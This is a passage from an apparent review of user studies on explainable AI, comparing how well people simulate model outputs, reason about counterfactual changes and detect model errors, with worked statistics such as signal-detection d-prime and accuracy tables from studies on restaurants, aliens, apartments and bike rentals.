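The flowchart is also harder to use for working out what would reverse the output. Following it down takes a few comparisons, but to reverse the output, people have to choose a cut-off to cross and then check whether the new branch leads to a different output. Some students always crossed the top cut-off, while others crossed the last one on the path, where the neighbouring branch usually had the opposite label.

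To examine this account, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer model of a participant. It has a memory, in which weights and cut-offs are easier to recall if they have come up often and recently, and it can use any of the strategies in the table. For each case it favours the strategy with the highest value

$$V = U - \gamma T$$

where $U$ is the probability of success, $T$ is the expected time and $\gamma$ is how much this participant minds spending time. The researchers adjusted three settings, including $\gamma$, to fit each person's answers in each session.

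CoXAM reproduced the gap between the two tasks. On the wine data, with the explanation on screen, its simulated users were right 72.1% of the time when they followed the flowchart to a prediction, but succeeded only 33.2% of the time when they crossed a cut-off to change the output. They also took shortcuts. In the rules group, CoXAM attributed about 43% of the attempted changes to repeating an earlier one, which is quick but was the least successful strategy. Across the 12 combinations of data, explanation and test condition, its average scores correlated with people's at 0.91 for prediction and 0.72 for the slider task. The researchers had fitted the model to the same people's answers, which makes this support weaker. Everyone made the predictions first, so tiredness or the lack of feedback may have lowered the later scores.

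The simulations point to another cause, which has little to do with users' reasoning. The researchers checked whether each simulated change would have reversed the output of the explanation, as well as that of the network:

| Strategy, with explanation on screen | Wine: network | Wine: explanation | Mushrooms: network | Mushrooms: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by a weight | 47.3% | 57.0% | 48.9% | 69.5% |
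| Adjust by feel | 50.3% | 55.8% | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Cross a cut-off | 33.2% | 61.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Repeat an earlier change | 20.9% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 43.0% |

Many changes that should have worked according to the explanation failed on the network. The explanation and the network agreed on 90% of the original cases, but a change that is "just enough" ends close to the point where the explanation switches from one type to the other, and the network may switch at a different point. Simulated users who overshot by more succeeded more often. People who carefully followed the explanation and the instructions could therefore lose marks because the explanation was slightly wrong. Scoring each change against both the explanation and the network would help to separate this problem from errors in reasoning. But even when changes were scored against the explanation, no strategy succeeded much more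 than 70% of the time, so the backward reasoning was probably hard in itself.

### Do counterfactual explanations improve predictions?

If people find it hard to work out counterfactuals, a designer could provide them. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether this helps people predict a system's decisions. Their 127 participants used a fictional app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten. Participants predicted the app's decision in each of 40 cases and then saw the actual decision. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that Sarah would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another read a causal explanation, for example that Sarah was over the limit because she drank four units. A control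 group saw only the decision. All three groups then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

Over both halves, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Someone guessing "over" or "under" would average 50%. Only the 4.6-point difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that counterfactual explanations improve prediction more than causal ones do. Participants nevertheless found counterfactual explanations more satisfying (27.8 against 22.8 on a scale from 8 to 40) and trusted the app more when given them.

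Warren and colleagues had expected a larger advantage, because psychologists have found that counterfactual statements make people consider more than one possibility. In an eye-tracking study they cite, people looked at one picture after hearing a causal statement but at several after hearing a counterfactual. Considering several possibilities also takes effort, which may be another reason counterfactual tasks are hard.

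Participants in all groups got better with practice at cases that focused on gender or on a full or empty stomach, but not at those about units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues think this is because gender and stomach had only two possible values in the app. If so, slider tasks may be especially demanding, because users have to work out how far to move a continuous feature, not just whether to change it.

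### Altered inputs that nobody would write

Hase and Bansal altered film reviews by automatically replacing up to about five words in a sentence with words that tend to appear in similar contexts. This produced unnatural phrases such as "devoid events". For data in tables, they changed between one and three features to random values, which could produce unrealistic combinations such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. They acknowledge that their altered reviews are often unlike real ones, and that realistic alterations are hard to generate automatically, especially when the aim is to change the output. They defend their approach by arguing that a model will produce an output for any input, and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour.

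That is a reasonable aim for finding a model's weaknesses, but it is less suitable for estimating how well people will predict what the model does in everyday use, where such inputs are rare. A student who has learned how the model treats normal reviews may not know what it will do with garbled English, and would lose marks as a result.

Warren and colleagues kept their alterations more realistic by changing one feature at a time, within plausible limits, in steps such as 15 kilograms or one unit of alcohol. Lage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing aliens, because nobody has expectations about what aliens like. However, this also meant that participants could not use general knowledge, which most users of a real system would have.

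## Error detection: judging whether an output is wrong

The difficulty of error detection depends on what the researcher counts as wrong, though it looks like the easiest of the three tasks because participants don't have to produce an output or an edit.

### Wrong by the model's rule, or wrong about the world

In verification, participants judge an output by the model's own rule, as in the example of the four restaurants. Waterschoot and colleagues used this standard for group recommendations, and Lage and colleagues used it for the aliens' meals.

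A working model always follows its own rule, so in a verification test the researcher has to make up the wrong outputs. Participants can work out the output themselves and compare it with the one on the screen, so verification is closely related to simulation. It is sometimes quicker, because participants who notice that restaurant A has a higher total than B can reject a recommendation of B without looking at C or D. Confirming that A is right still means checking every restaurant.

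An output can also be what the model gives and still be false about the world. The film-review model's output of "positive" for the "Pretty much sucks" review passes verification, but the review is negative. The question "Is this output correct?" therefore has opposite answers under the two standards, and participants need to know which one to apply. To spot this mistake, they have to understand the English review, and knowing the model's rule is neither necessary nor sufficient.

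### Why an explanation may not expose a mistake

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, put this distinction into a formal framework. For an input $X$, $f(X)$ is the true answer and $g(X)$ is the model's output. The model's error is

$$z(X) = \mathbb{1}\left[f(X) \neq g(X)\right]$$

which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. For the review above, $f$ is negative, $g$ is positive and $z$ is 1. Each person has their own approximation of all three functions, and a test of understanding measures how close one of these approximations comes to the real thing. Simulation and counterfactual tasks test people's grasp of $g$. So does verification, even though it looks like a test of errors. Only a test that uses the truth as its standard measures their grasp of $z$.

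When a model has only two possible outputs and the user can see which one it gave, knowing whether the output is wrong ($z$) is equivalent to knowing the correct answer ($f$). If the model wrongly answers "positive", the correct answer must be "negative". In some tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, people already know $f$ and can find errors by comparing the model's output with their own answer. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks. In discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or detecting fake hotel reviews, people don't know the answer, and an explanation might seem most useful.

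Chen and colleagues' main result is that, without assumptions about what users already know of the subject, explanations can improve understanding of $g$ but not of $f$ or $z$. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce explanations by analysing the model, without consulting the true answers. Their explanations can therefore help someone who can't see the output predict it. Someone who can see the output no longer needs that help, and has only to judge whether the output is true. Chen and colleagues assume that the output is already the best answer the model can give, so an explanation drawn from the model can't improve on it. A person with no relevant knowledge should then accept every output, with or without an explanation.

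One example is an alien who understands no human language and has to judge how a model sorts texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category. But the alien can't tell whether texts containing the string really are about sport, so it can't tell when the model is wrong.

The assumption about the best answer doesn't cover how doubtful that answer is. A lending model might output "will repay" with 51% confidence for one applicant and 99% for another. If those figures are roughly accurate, an explanation that revealed them would help even someone who knew nothing about lending decide which output to doubt. On a test where half the outputs are wrong, rejecting the doubtful ones would raise that person's score. The result is therefore more convincing for explanations that only list which features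 mattered.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar conclusion about a very different user. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the input and the output and knows how often each combination goes with each true answer. This decision-maker already has all the information that an explanation calculated from the same input and output could provide, so the explanation can't improve their decisions. The alien gains nothing either, because it knows too little. Explanations can help the people in between, who know something about the subject but may not notice or use all the information in front of them.

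According to Chen and colleagues, an explanation can give users reason to suspect an output by showing that the model relied on something irrelevant, or that it used a relevant feature in the wrong direction, for example by treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. But this depends on the users' beliefs being right. One model for spotting fake reviews of Chicago hotels treats the word "Chicago" as an important clue, which is useful because people who invent a stay tend to give fewer specific details. Most people would consider the word irrelevant, and a user who rejected outputs for relying on it would reject correct ones. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about errors to the explanation itself, such as how often the model is right when it relies on "Chicago".

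### An experiment on agreement

To examine the role of intuitions, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age and education, a prediction from an invented model, and a highlight on whichever of the two features supposedly mattered more to the model. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "Feature A" and "Feature B" so that general knowledge about incomes would be of little use.

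People who saw anonymous features agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, against 54.3% for people who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on a model when they have no intuitions of their own. But the size and even the direction of the gap depend on which cases the researchers chose, because they made half the predictions contradict common sense (a low income for a young person with a master's degree, for example). Among the 70 people who saw the real names and held the expected beliefs about income, agreement was about 24% on those predictions and 87% on the others. With fewer counterintuitive predictions, people with intuitions might have agreed with the model more often than people without them.

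A second comparison better isolates the effect of the explanation. The same 70 people saw the model predict a high income for a young person with a master's degree, once with education highlighted and once with age. The prediction was equally plausible both times, but youth is an odd reason for a high income. The comparison also included the mirror-image cases of older people with little schooling. Across both sets of cases, participants agreed with the model in 127 of 140 judgments (90.7%) when the highlight made sense and 117 of 140 (83.6%) when it didn't. The difference was statistically significant, so people seem to judge an output partly by whether its explanation fits their beliefs.

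None of this measures error detection, because the profiles were invented and had no true incomes. The researchers could record whether people agreed with the model, but not whether they were right to. Every participant also saw explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations help people find mistakes. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't directly validate their theorems.

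### The apartment with three bathrooms

The study of apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did test whether people corrected a model's mistakes. It consisted of four experiments with 3,800 participants in all. The simpler of their two models used this formula, in dollars:

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The formula works fairly well for ordinary apartments but ignores the number of bedrooms. It prices a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet at $1.19 million, but the apartment sold for $649,000. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000. To realise that this is too high, people have to know that a third bathroom adds little to the value of a one-bedroom home, and the formula doesn't show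 this.

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups used a model with either two or eight features and a formula that was either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. For each apartment, people with a model guessed what it would estimate, saw its estimate, and then gave their own opinion of the price. When the model overestimated the price, the gap between a person's opinion and the model's estimate showed how much that person had corrected it.

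People who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't, even though the two-feature formula had made the model easier to predict. For the less unusual two-bathroom apartment, seeing a formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results.

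Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. Predicting the model's estimate may have fixed a high number in people's minds, especially if they predicted it well. The figures on the screen may also have distracted them from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew about the model. When they later saw its estimates, those with a visible formula corrected the large mistakes about as well as everyone else.

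The fourth experiment, with 800 people, helps separate the two explanations. It used only the two-feature model, and nobody had to predict its estimates. People who saw the formula still corrected the mistakes less, so predicting can't have been the whole cause. Seeing the formula made no significant difference among participants who got a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the idea that the formula drew attention away from the oddity, although the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

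In Chen and colleagues' framework, the formula improved people's understanding of $g$ and worsened their understanding of $z$. Participants without a model gave lower prices for the odd apartments, so people apparently knew enough about $f$ to spot the errors, but the formula seems to have kept those who saw it from using that knowledge.

Other explanations have helped people find faults. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants were significantly more successful at identifying a flawed game-playing AI with counterfactual explanations. When asked which part of the explanation had helped, they most often chose the highlights (204 of 600 responses). Like the message about bathrooms, the highlights may have directed people to where something was wrong.

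### Finding where a model goes wrong

People can also learn where a model tends to fail, instead of judging one output at a time. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested this with a model that predicts bike rentals from the time, season and weather. They deliberately trained it on too little data, which raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as higher predicted rentals in strong wind.

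Their 42 participants first studied 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They could see graphs of how each feature affected the predictions and received feedback on the model's accuracy and their own. After predicting rentals for new cases without feedback, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it failed. A question about where it failed asked them to pick the range of a feature, such as wind speed, in which the model made a substantial error.

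| Measure | Options per question | Chance level | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding | 5 | 0.20 | about 0.48 |
| Error identification | 6 | 0.17 | about 0.33 |

Participants therefore answered just under four of the eight questions about the model correctly, compared with 1.6 expected from guessing. They answered only about 2.6 of the questions about its errors correctly, compared with 1.3 expected from guessing. They did better than chance on both sets, but by a smaller margin on the questions about errors.

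Kruschel and colleagues counted a range as wrong if the weak model differed most there from a model trained on all the data. The standard of error is therefore the better model, rather than the weak model's own rule or the truth itself. This is a sensible substitute for the truth because it picks out systematic faults rather than unlucky single cases. But the better model makes mistakes too, and a participant who noticed a fault that both models shared would get no credit.

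The same people predicted rentals better than the weak model did, with an average error of 99 rentals against the model's 121 on the same cases. They could correct the model's mistakes even though they often couldn't say where those mistakes were. Some may have already known that fewer people cycle in a gale, which would improve their predictions without teaching them anything about the model. These participants had also practised on many of the model's failures, whereas the apartment buyers saw the strange apartments only at the end.

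These results are preliminary, and they don't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone in the study saw the graphs. The researchers compared two kinds of help with reading the graphs, a chatbot and a page of written answers. The chatbot group scored 0.34 on error identification and the other group scored 0.31. The difference was not significant, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

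### Telling skill from suspicion

Even with a clear standard of error, the share of correct answers can mislead. It depends on how well someone distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, but also on how readily they call an output wrong. The second tendency is response bias. Suppose a trusting user and a suspicious user each judge 20 outputs, of which 10 are wrong:

| | Errors caught | Right outputs accepted | Score on this test | Score if a fifth of outputs were wrong |
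|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Suspicious user | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

A trusting user might catch 60% of the wrong outputs and accept all the correct ones, while a suspicious user catches 90% of the wrong outputs and accepts 70% of the correct ones. If half the outputs are wrong, both score 0.80. If only a fifth were wrong and both behaved the same way, the trusting user would score $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 0.92$ and the suspicious user $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74$. If four fifths were wrong, the suspicious user would lead by 0.86 to 0.68. The proportion of errors in the test can therefore determine which user, or which explanation, appears to do best. When a fifth of the outputs are wrong, people persuaded by an explanation to accept everything score 0.80 without detecting any errors.

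Signal detection theory can be used to measure skill and bias separately. Psychologists have long used it for tasks such as spotting a faint signal, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The hit rate $H$ is the share of wrong outputs that the person calls wrong, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of right outputs that they call wrong. The trusting user has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and the suspicious user has 0.9 and 0.3.

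The theory supposes that every output gives the person some impression of wrongness, and that they call it wrong if the impression passes a threshold. Impressions from right outputs form one bell curve. Impressions from wrong outputs form another of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

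Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell right from wrong outputs has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d-prime of 0, however suspicious they are. The position of the threshold is a separate number:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

A positive $c$ means the person is reluctant to call outputs wrong, and a negative $c$ means they are quick to do so.

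The trusting user's false-alarm rate is 0, which would make d-prime infinite because $\Phi^{-1}(0)$ is minus infinity. One remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items it is divided by. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people recognise AI teammates. The trusting user's hit and false-alarm rates become 6.5/11 and 0.5/11, and the suspicious user's become 9.5/11 and 3.5/11. The d-primes are then 1.92 for the trusting user and 1.57 for the suspicious user, with thresholds of 0.73 and −0.31.

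The trusting user now looks somewhat more skilled, but ten items of each kind are too few to be sure. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses another correction, which changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. Replacing the 0 with 0.5/10 gives nearly equal d-primes of 1.90 and 1.81. With either correction, the difference in thresholds is clear. Many studies ask far fewer questions. Waterschoot and colleagues set each person two error-detection questions, which is enough to calculate a group's average score but not to measure how suspicious any individual is.

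### Equal scores from different habits

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a real tie of this kind. High-school graduates judged a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The researchers chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems, and paid them extra for each correct judgment. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation. The first three columns of figures below follow from the study's totals, and the d-primes come from pooling each group's answers:

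| What participants saw with the problem | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 46.7% | 39.1% | 53.8% | 0.19 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 47.9% | 35.4% | 56.2% | 0.32 |
| An argument for the answer | 41.7% | 25.0% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| The model's full reasoning | 44.8% | 24.0% | 60.4% | 0.58 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53.1% | 32.3% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

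People who read the full reasoning were as accurate as people who read a two-sided explanation, but they accepted more of the right answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The d-primes don't support this, since they are nearly the same for both groups. The groups differed mainly in their threshold for accepting an answer.

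It is also uncertain whether either explanation improved detection. The gap in accuracy between these groups and the people who saw only the answer is less than seven points, which chance could easily produce with so few participants. The results for the one-sided argument show more clearly why relying on accuracy can mislead. The argument raised overall accuracy from 53.8% to 58.3% only because people accepted more right answers, and they caught fewer wrong ones than people who had no explanation.

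## Studies that gave the same people several kinds of task

Scores from separate experiments can't show which task is harder, because the people, models and explanations all differ. For a fairer comparison, researchers have to give the same people several kinds of task about the same system.

Few studies have given the same people several kinds of task. Of the 32 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, they cite only two for counterfactual reasoning, by Friedler and colleagues (2019) and Lucic and colleagues (2020). Both teams also asked participants to predict the model's output. For the counterfactual task, Friedler and colleagues asked what the model would output for an altered input, while Lucic and colleagues had participants alter the input themselves.

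### A set of questions that later studies borrowed

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, wrote a broader set of questions, which two later teams adapted. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in a patch of forest were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then after seeing the model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw importance scores, feature weights, similar cases or a counterfactual explanation.

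At the end, participants answered the questions about the model. They predicted its output, picked a change that would alter the output, and judged whether an output was wrong. They also said which features mattered most or least, and how changing one feature would affect the prediction.

Later papers summarise the results slightly differently. Papantonis and Belle (2023) say in *Why not both?* that explanations of single outputs improved people's answers, while explanations of the whole model improved their ratings of their own understanding. Waterschoot and colleagues attribute the better answers to counterfactual explanations and displays of feature importance. Wang and Yin's follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, describes three experiments with simpler and more complex models. When participants knew little about the subject, many explanations did not improve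 their understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty or judgment of when to trust it. Feature weights worked better when participants knew more about the subject. All these conclusions treat understanding as a single quantity, so they don't show whether an explanation that helped with simulation also helped with counterfactual questions.

Papantonis and Belle tested 112 people, in four groups, on a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, and scored each type of question separately. After 28 rounds of predicting salaries with the model's help, participants answered nine questions, two each on simulation, counterfactuals, error detection and the features that mattered overall, and one on the feature that mattered most for a particular person. On every type except error detection, the group that had seen SHAP explanations did better than the group that had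 seen only predictions.

The question about a particular person shows how much can depend on a single item. In the group with explanations, 64.3% answered it correctly, while nobody in the other three groups did. Some people in those three groups should have guessed correctly, so the question probably drew them to a plausible wrong answer. They might have done much better with a different person's profile. Papantonis and Belle also gave the group with explanations an advantage by admitting only people who had passed a short quiz on reading the charts.

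Researchers changed the meaning of "error" as they adapted the questions. Papantonis and Belle asked whether the model was right about someone's salary, which participants had been judging throughout the experiment. Waterschoot and colleagues instead judged errors against the system's own rule.

### Restaurants for friends and meals for aliens

The restaurant experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues gave each task type equal weight. They recruited 290 people online and kept the 271 who passed attention checks. Participants saw five friends' ratings of ten restaurants. The friends had already visited three of the restaurants, so the system had to choose from the other seven. Four of the friends had similar tastes, and the fifth disagreed with them.

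Each participant dealt with only one of three recommendation rules. The additive rule picks the restaurant with the highest total rating. Approval voting counts how many ratings are above 3 and picks the restaurant with the most. Least misery looks at each restaurant's lowest rating and picks the restaurant where that is highest. With the invented ratings below, each rule picks a different restaurant:

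| Restaurant | Five friends' ratings | Total | Ratings above 3 | Lowest rating | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5, 5, 5, 3, 2 | 20 | 3 | 2 | Additive rule |
| F | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 17 | 4 | 1 | Approval voting |
| G | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 16 | 1 | 3 | Least misery |

About a third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a sentence, and a third got the sentence and a bar chart. Under the additive rule, the sentence gave the highest total rating as the reason for the choice, and the chart had a line showing each restaurant's total. Under the least misery rule, the sentence gave a vaguer reason, that nobody in the group had "a real problem with it", and didn't mention comparing the lowest ratings.

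Participants practised on six groups of friends. For each group they chose a restaurant, saw the system's choice, and chose again, so even people without explanations saw six examples from which they could work out the rule. The test had two questions of each type about new groups, in the same form as the earlier example with three friends.

Lage and colleagues had used similar tasks six years earlier, with more questions and more control over the explanations. They recruited 900 people for six experiments, three about meals for aliens and three about medicines for them. The explanation was a set of rules that stayed on screen. One rule read "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables", meaning the alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy on a rainy day. Participants ticked foods that would suit the alien (simulation), judged whether a suggested meal would suit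 it (verification), or judged whether changing one observation would change whether the meal suited it (counterfactual).

Each person answered 12 or 18 questions, a third of each type. Lage and colleagues kept only people who got three practice questions right, one of each type, at the first or second attempt. They also dropped six people who spent more than five minutes on one question, which left 367 of the 900. The screening removed people who were clicking through for the money, but also people who found one of the tasks too hard. So the accuracy scores are probably higher, and the gaps between tasks may be smaller, than they would be in a less selected group.

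### Accuracy: the counterfactual questions were hardest

Waterschoot and colleagues reported the following average scores, where 1 means that everyone answered both questions correctly. The average time per question is in brackets.

| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 (51.5 s) | 0.52 (113.2 s) | 0.82 (36.8 s) |
| Text | 0.81 (58.5 s) | 0.54 (114.3 s) | 0.91 (39.0 s) |
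| Text and chart | 0.74 (48.4 s) | 0.53 (111.6 s) | 0.84 (39.5 s) |

In every row, people did best on error detection and worst on the counterfactual questions. The error-detection questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four, so guessing accounts for part of the gap.

An average of 0.52 could mean that everyone found the counterfactual questions about equally hard, or that some people could do them and others couldn't. The standard deviation, 0.43 in the group without explanations, helps to tell these apart. Let $p_1$ be the share of people who got one of the two questions right and $p_2$ the share who got both. The average score and the average squared score then give

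$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_1 + p_2 = 0.52 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{4}p_1 + p_2 = 0.43^2 + 0.52^2 \approx 0.455$$

About 39% of people got both questions right, 35% got neither and, by subtraction, about 26% got exactly one. If everyone had had the same 52% chance on each question, about half would have got exactly one right. People therefore seem to have differed a good deal in whether they could answer this kind of question at all. Some of that difference may come from the three recommendation rules, since the group includes people who dealt with each one.

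Lage and colleagues also found that people did worst on counterfactual questions. Across the six experiments, they estimated that the odds of a right answer on a counterfactual question were between 18% and 69% of the odds on a simulation question. Someone who got 90% of simulation questions right would then get between 62% and 86% of counterfactual questions right. The gap was clear in five experiments and less certain in the sixth. People were slightly more accurate on verification than on simulation in all six, though in most the difference could be due to chance.

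People in this study did worse on the counterfactual questions than on the verification questions. Guessing can't explain the difference, because both kinds were yes-or-no questions with a chance level of 50%.

The tasks had the same order of difficulty in both studies, even though the materials were very different and so were the counterfactual questions. But error detection was easiest in studies that defined an error by the system's own rule. In the bike-rental study by Kruschel and colleagues, which used a better model as the standard, participants did worse at finding errors than at answering questions about how the model worked.

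### Time: checking an answer was not always quicker

Counterfactual questions about restaurants took nearly two minutes on average, about twice as long as simulation questions and three times as long as error-detection questions. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that people answered these by working through several simulations in a row. Individual times varied widely, especially for simulation questions with a text explanation, where the standard deviation was 114 seconds.

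In the alien experiments, people answered simulation questions fastest. Lage and colleagues estimated that verification questions took 4 to 16 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and counterfactual questions 9 to 21 seconds longer. These estimates cover only correct answers, whereas Waterschoot and colleagues reported the average over all answers. Lage and colleagues think people began the verification and counterfactual questions by simulating the rules, and then had more work to do.

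| | Restaurants | Aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Most to least accurate | Error detection, simulation, counterfactual | Verification, simulation, counterfactual |
| Quickest to slowest | Error detection, simulation, counterfactual | Simulation, verification, counterfactual (in five of six experiments) |
| To answer a simulation question | Find the one restaurant that the rule picks | Tick any foods that suit the alien |
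| To check an output | Decide whether the restaurant shown is the one that the rule picks | Decide whether a meal of two foods suits the alien |

The scoring of the simulation task may explain why the two studies disagree about speed. Lage and colleagues accepted any combination of suitable kinds of food, so people could stop as soon as they found one, but to verify a meal they had to consider two foods from different categories. In the restaurant study, the simulation question had only one right answer, and finding it could mean comparing all seven restaurants, whereas people could often reject a wrong recommendation sooner.

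The order of the questions is another possible cause. Lage and colleagues always gave people a verification question, then a simulation question, then a counterfactual question, and repeated this cycle. Practice or tiredness can't have made much difference, because on average each type came only one place later than the one before it. But every verification question after the first came straight after a counterfactual question, the hardest type. People may have needed a few seconds to readjust, and because the order was fixed, we can't separate this delay from the difficulty of verification itself. Some people in early trials had confused the verification and counterfactual questions, so Lage and colleagues highlighted each type in a different colour.

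### Did the explanations matter more for some tasks than for others?

So far, these are level differences. To find a ranking difference, one has to compare explanations within each task.

Waterschoot and colleagues registered a plan, before collecting data, to test whether explanations affected the combined score from all six questions. They found no significant effect (F = 1.49, p = 0.23). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and is expected to be near 1 if explanations make no difference. The average combined scores were about 0.69 without an explanation, 0.75 with text, and 0.70 with text and a chart. By a rough calculation, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.15 between the best and worst groups, but could easily have missed a gap of 0.05.

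The recommendation rule did make a significant difference (F = 4.08, p = 0.018). People given the least misery rule scored higher than those given approval voting. Perhaps people found it hard to guess that approval voting ignores the difference between a 4 and a 5. If so, the sentence that mentioned ratings above 3 should have been especially helpful, but the study found no sign that explanations worked better for one rule than for another (F = 0.44, p = 0.78). The pattern was slightly different for people's ratings of their own understanding, which were significantly higher for the additive rule than for approval voting.

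On all three tasks, text explanations had the highest average, the chart came second and no explanation came last, so any one of the tasks would have given the same ranking. Most of the gaps are tiny, and the order could be due to chance. The largest gap is text's nine-point advantage over no explanation on error detection, which is a little more than twice its standard error. That might be a real benefit that the combined score hid, but there were six comparisons between an explanation and no explanation, and the largest of six gaps will often look impressive by chance.

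Waterschoot and colleagues considered whether the scenarios had been too easy for an explanation to help. They argued against this partly because participants rated their own understanding lower after the six questions than before, though the final average was still 5.51 on a scale up to 7. In the crowd-lending study by Chromik and colleagues, taking a test had not lowered people's ratings. The restaurant questions may have made people more aware that they were struggling, but a fall in confidence is only indirect evidence that a task is hard.

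The separate scores are better evidence. On the counterfactual questions, people without explanations scored 0.52, so there was plenty of room for improvement, but explanations added only one or two points. On error detection, people without explanations already scored 0.82, which left less room for improvement. Waterschoot and colleagues think the most likely reason for the null result is that people learned enough from the ratings and earlier recommendations and didn't bother with the explanations.

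Lage and colleagues had no group without explanations. They made the rules more or less complicated and measured how this affected each task. Some rules relied on intermediate concepts, combinations of conditions that appeared more than once, such as a "bad day" that means rainy and grumpy. They estimated that:

- each extra concept added about 6 seconds to the time for a correct answer
- giving the concepts names and defining them on separate lines, instead of writing the conditions out inside the rules, added another 8 to 13 seconds
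- each extra line of rules added about 1 second, and each extra food or drug category in a rule's outcome added about 2
- repeating the same condition in more of the rules had no clear effect.

The researchers were surprised that separate definitions slowed people down, since one might expect people to prefer several short rules to a few long ones. People may have spent the extra time looking up the definitions.

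These effects ran in the same direction for simulation, verification and counterfactual questions. Rules that were quicker to use for one task were generally quicker for the others, so the tasks again differed in level but didn't clearly rank the rules differently. However, Lage and colleagues judged this from graphs. Their statistical model estimated one effect of complexity for all three tasks together and didn't test whether it was larger for some of them. If an extra concept added four seconds to a simulation question and eight to a counterfactual one, that analysis wouldn't show the difference.

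The experiment also can't show whether complexity harms accuracy more on some tasks than on others, because complexity had no clear effect on accuracy in any task. Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and participants apparently coped with more complex rules by taking longer. Accuracy was much lower in early trials with time limits.

The explanations within each study were similar, so different tasks were unlikely to produce different rankings. The alien rule sets were all the same kind of explanation, and the people who saw the bar chart about restaurants also read the same sentence as the text group. Explanations that differ more, such as weights and flowcharts, give people different information and might suit different tasks.

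### How firm is the comparison between tasks?

Waterschoot and colleagues recommend that researchers measure understanding with a variety of tasks, because different types of task "lead to divergent results". Their analysis of the separate tasks was exploratory. They had planned to use the combined score and separated the tasks afterwards to see why people's scores varied so much. They reported averages for each task but no statistical test of the differences between them.

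The gap is nevertheless too large to be explained by the particular people who took part. Across all 271 participants, the average scores were about 0.76 for simulation and 0.53 for counterfactual questions, each with a sampling error of only about 0.02 or 0.03. The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Each person answered two of each type, and an unusually tricky pair of counterfactual questions could have produced much of the gap, however many people answered them.

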